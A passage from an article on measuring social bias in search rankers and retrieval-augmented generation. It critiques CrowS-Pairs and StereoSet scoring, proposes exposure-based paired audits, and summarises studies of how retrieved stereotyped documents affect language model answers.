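They also criticise the way the benchmarks turn pairs into a score. Every pair counts equally, however harmful the stereotype, and neither benchmark tests for statistical significance. For RoBERTa-Large's 57.3 percent on the 262 gender pairs, the 95 percent margin of error is about 6 points, so the result is only just distinguishable from 50 percent.

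Later papers also calculate the CrowS-Pairs score in different ways. *MASCRDM* (2026), which applies the test to models that predict text from left to right, adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in each sentence. This brings back the advantage of common names that the original method was designed to remove. Meade and colleagues scored only the words that differ, the reverse of the original method. The ideal score is 50 percent in all three versions, but their results aren't comparable.

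Repairing the pairs seems to help. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) edited the gender examples in both datasets so that only the gender changes within a pair. For instance, "Her mother was very nurturing/masculine" became two pairs that each compare a mother with a father. They then checked whether the two benchmarks ranked the same models in the same order.

| Version of the data | Correlation between the two benchmarks |
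|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 |
| Edited | 0.45 |
| Edited, with a similar mix of stereotypes in both | 0.67 |

The exact figures are uncertain because the published significance levels imply a sample of about 20 models, several of them variants of the same few. Still, the original benchmarks agreed only weakly, even though both are meant to measure gender stereotypes in the same kind of model.

### Counting wins

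The obvious way to turn such a test into a ranking audit is to give a ranker both texts of each pair and count how often the stereotyped one scores higher:

$$\text{win rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,s(q_i, d_i^{\,\text{st}}) > s(q_i, d_i^{\,\text{co}})\,\right]$$

Here *s(q, d)* is the relevance score of document *d* for query *q*. The superscripts mark the stereotyped text and its counterpart, *N* is the number of pairs, and the bracket is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. As in CrowS-Pairs, a result of 50 percent would count as fair.

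Neither benchmark supplies queries, and good ones are hard to find. For the sentences about driving, "are women bad drivers" would favour the sentence about women because the query mentions them. "Who are the worst drivers" mentions no group and is something people might type. But another pair describes Tyrone or Jack jumping out of the shadows and stealing a pole, and it is hard to think of a search where either sentence would be a useful result.

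A relevance score also doesn't show that a ranker treats a text as true, because a page that debunks a stereotype and a page that repeats it are both relevant to a search about it. Some rankers do use probabilities, but not the kind that CrowS-Pairs measures. MonoT5, for instance, scores a document by the probability it assigns to the word "true" as the answer to whether the document is relevant.

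The test sentences are also much shorter than real documents. According to Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, the gender examples average 12 words in CrowS-Pairs and 8 in StereoSet, while passages in MS MARCO average 56. Changing one word alters a much larger share of a short sentence, so the test probably exaggerates the effect the same change would have in a real passage.

Ties cause a less obvious problem. If the query contains none of the words that differ between two texts of equal length, BM25 gives both texts the same score. Neither text wins, so the formula gives a win rate of 0 percent. On the CrowS-Pairs scale, that would mean an extreme lean against stereotypes, even though the scores were equal. Counting each tie as half a win gives the correct figure of 50 percent.

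### From a score gap to exposure

Even with good queries and documents, a win rate does not account for the other documents in the list. A score gap of 0.01 can move a passage fifty places in a crowded list and none in a sparse one, but each counts as one win.

Two versions can therefore differ greatly in exposure even when each has a win rate of 50 percent. In this invented example, each version wins two of four queries.

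| Query | Higher-scoring version | Rank of stereotyped version | Rank of counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Stereotyped | 1 | 8 |
| B | Stereotyped | 2 | 12 |
| C | Counterpart | 31 | 30 |
| D | Counterpart | 45 | 44 |

Within the top ten, the stereotyped versions have a total exposure of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, and the counterparts have 0.32. The ranker passes the win-rate test, although it gives the stereotyped versions about five times as much exposure. A ranker can also fail the test when users would see no difference. If the stereotyped version always scored 0.0001 higher but this never changed its rank, the win rate would still be 100 percent.

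Blodgett and colleagues raise a similar objection to the original benchmarks. If a model assigns both sentences a very low probability, the difference between them may mean little. The same problem arises for a ranker when both texts in a pair rank around 4,000th.

### How rankers mix gender with relevance

One version of a document can also rank higher than another for reasons unrelated to gender. Chen and colleagues traced how this happens in five bi-encoders, using the matched documents in Grep-BiasIR. Their main method, activation patching, shows which parts of a model carry the difference between two versions of a document.

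1. Run the model on the lower-scoring version and record its score.
2. Run it on the higher-scoring version and save the numbers that each part of the model produces.
3. Run the lower-scoring version again, but replace the numbers in one part with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the score rises. If it rises, that part carries some of the difference.

The size of the effect is

$$\text{patching effect} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{low}}}{\sqrt{1 + (s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}})^2}}$$

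where the three scores are those of the patched run, the lower-scoring version and the higher-scoring version. The denominator keeps pairs with tiny gaps from dominating the average. Chen and colleagues describe an effect of 1 as a full explanation of the gap, but the formula never quite gets there. A patch that closes the whole gap has an effect of 0.71 if the gap is 1, and only 0.10 if the gap is 0.1. Small effects in their results can therefore matter more than they seem to.

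The gender signal was already present in the word embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each word before it considers the context. It then reached the final score mainly through a few attention heads (components that pass information between words) in the last two layers. The pattern was similar in all five models, although in MiniLM the signal was spread over more heads.

The same heads paid more attention to words from the query when a document was relevant, so they seem to help match documents to queries. To test what the heads do, Chen and colleagues replaced the heads' output with its average over the dataset. This narrowed the score gaps, especially between male and female versions. It did not narrow the largest gaps between neutral and gendered versions. In those cases the query usually contained the neutral word, as in the query about a partner who is too tall, so a paired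 test would count the word match as a gender effect.

This overlap also makes the bias harder to remove. Chen and colleagues tried adding a "steering" vector, calculated from the difference between male and female versions, while the model was running. Adding it to the word embeddings shrank the gaps whichever way they steered, possibly because it acted as random noise. Adding it to the late attention heads let them shift the scores towards either gender, but they warn that this might also disrupt word matching. If a ranker's win rate moves to 50 percent after such a change, an auditor should check that the ranker still finds the right documents.

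The experiments used small bi-encoders, and the analysis focused on attention heads, though early results suggested that other components also play a part. The experiments don't show whether larger rankers built on language models mix gender and relevance in the same way.

### Does bias inside a model predict bias in its results?

A test of a model's internal preferences would still be useful if it predicted what users see. The internal measure Ratz tested, based on query vectors, agreed only moderately with actual search results. Her intermediate measure, based on selected documents, is closer to a win rate. It agreed strongly with those results across rankers, but not within two of the rankers.

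These findings are compatible if the rankers differ a lot from one another. One ranker may be more biased than another on both measures, yet do worst on different topics in the intermediate test than in its search results. The intermediate test would then help an auditor choose a ranker but not find the queries with the most skewed results.

A ranker that hardly reacts to gendered words would do well on a paired test, but it can still return skewed results, as BM25 does.

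In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) studied how bias in the components of a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system relates to bias in the whole system. A RAG system retrieves documents, and a language model uses them to write an answer. They asked questions whose answer could be a man or a woman, such as one asking for a famous athlete known for breaking records. Their measure, adapted from Rank Bias, is the share of texts about women minus the share about men. The retriever, a bi-encoder called GTE-base, scored −0.25 on the documents it returned.

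| Language model | Alone | With a retrieved document |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.52 | −0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.61 | −0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.57 | −0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.53 | −0.51 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.51 | −0.52 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.67 | −0.66 |

All six models leaned further towards men than the retriever did. With a retrieved document, three leaned slightly less towards men, as we might expect, but the other three leaned slightly further. Changes this small may well be due to chance, given that the test had 145 questions. Kim and colleagues conclude that it is hard to predict a system's bias from the biases of its parts.

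The effect of changing the retriever was more regular. They retrained it many times to return more documents about women, and selected 20 versions that covered the full range of bias. For each language model, the bias of the answers rose roughly in a straight line with the bias of the retriever:

$$R = s \cdot E + L + \varepsilon$$

Here *R* is the whole system's bias, *E* the retriever's and *L* that of the language model alone. The slope *s* measures how strongly the answers follow the documents, and *ε* covers everything else, such as document quality. An auditor has to measure *s* for each system, and *ε* can be large. On political questions, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.85 alone and −0.50 with retrieval (negative scores mean liberal answers). The retriever also leaned liberal, so a positive slope would have lowered the score further, and *ε* must have been at least 0.35.

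The retriever usually had to be biased in the opposite direction from the language model to bring the whole system's bias to zero. A retriever that looks perfectly fair by itself could therefore be the wrong choice for a balanced system.

However, Kim and colleagues measured the retriever's bias from the documents it returned, not from its vectors or likelihoods. They found a linear relationship between bias in search results and bias in answers, which doesn't support replacing an audit of results with a sentence test. The relationship also applies to systems that retrieve a single document, and *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that the method is hard to extend to several documents.

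### How retrieved documents change a language model's bias

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) gave language models ten documents at a time. They built a collection of 64,142 short texts from nine bias datasets, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and could limit retrieval to the stereotyped texts or to their counterparts.

The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark that includes questions that don't give enough information to answer them. In one, a man and a woman are late for a meeting, and the model has to say who was the secretary. The right answer is "unknown". The bias score is the percentage of stereotypical answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotypical ones, so zero is ideal. The table shows results for four of the 16 models on gender questions of this kind.

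| Language model | No retrieval | Stereotyped texts | All texts | Counterparts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

Stereotyped texts raised the score of all 16 models, and for ten of them the 95 percent confidence intervals with and without retrieval didn't overlap. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct looked almost unbiased by itself, so a test of the language model alone would have missed the problem. The paper reports that the counterparts lowered every model's score, but its figures show small rises for three, including o4-mini. Retrieved texts made much less difference when the question contained enough information to answer it.

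The choice of retriever also mattered. The averages below are across five language models that could retrieve from the whole collection.

| Retriever | Stereotyped texts among those retrieved | Average bias score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.4 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 49% | 6.2 |
| BM25 | 46% | 10.0 |
| Contriever | 59% | 7.9 |

BM25 retrieved the smallest share of stereotyped texts, but the answers generated from its results were the most biased. Perhaps its texts shared more words with the question and so had more influence on the answer. Even an accurate count of stereotyped documents in the results doesn't fully predict how biased a language model's answers will be. On average, the bias score rose sharply with the first three retrieved documents, then levelled off or fell after about five.

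Fixes that work without retrieval can fail with it. One prompting method, which first replaces the groups in the question with placeholders, cut the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 10.02 to 0.69 without retrieval, but only from 24.01 to 23.0 with stereotyped texts. Having another model first summarise the texts neutrally worked better, lowering the score to 18.30.

These results show how strongly stereotyped documents can affect an answer, but not how often that happens in practice. Few real collections consist of one-sentence stereotypes, and many of these sentences have the flaws that Blodgett and colleagues described.

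### Repairing the paired test

Paired tests have an advantage over audits of ordinary results. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that they isolate the effect of an identity by keeping everything else the same. If a ranker moves a passage down when "he" becomes "she", the wording is the cause, whereas an ordinary search that returns mostly passages about men could reflect either the ranker or the collection. The auditor also doesn't need to label documents or choose a target distribution. The method is therefore well suited to checking whether a new version of a ranker reacts to gender more than the old one did.

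A paired test can keep these strengths and still measure what users see if the auditor makes a few changes.

1. Use natural queries that name no group. They can come from search logs or crowd workers.
2. Match the documents for relevance. Both versions should be of normal length and answer the query equally well, and people should check this for each version. The auditor should also remove pairs in which the query contains a word that appears in only one version.
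3. Put each version separately into the same list of real results and record its rank.
4. Report the difference in exposure as well as the win rate, and count ties as half a win.

The average exposure gap is

$$\text{exposure gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,w(r_i^{\,\text{st}}) - w(r_i^{\,\text{co}})\,\right]$$

where the two values of *r* are the ranks of the stereotyped version and its counterpart, and *w* is the position weight, set to zero below the cut-off. For the four invented queries with a win rate of 50 percent, the gap is (1.63 − 0.32) / 4 = 0.33. That is a third of the weight of first place, so the problem is now visible. Gaps in opposite directions can still cancel out, so the auditor should also report the average absolute gap.

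The number of pairs limits what such a test can detect. With one pair for each of the 118 queries in Grep-BiasIR, the 95 percent margin of error for a win rate is about 9 percentage points, so a result of 58 percent could be due to chance.

For race, an auditor would have to write new documents, because few web pages say that someone is white, and a page edited to say so would stand out. The 516 race pairs in CrowS-Pairs could still serve as a list of stereotypes that crowd workers consider common. An auditor could pick the stereotypes that people might encounter in a search, write neutral queries about their subjects, and ask members of the groups concerned which skews in the results would do harm.
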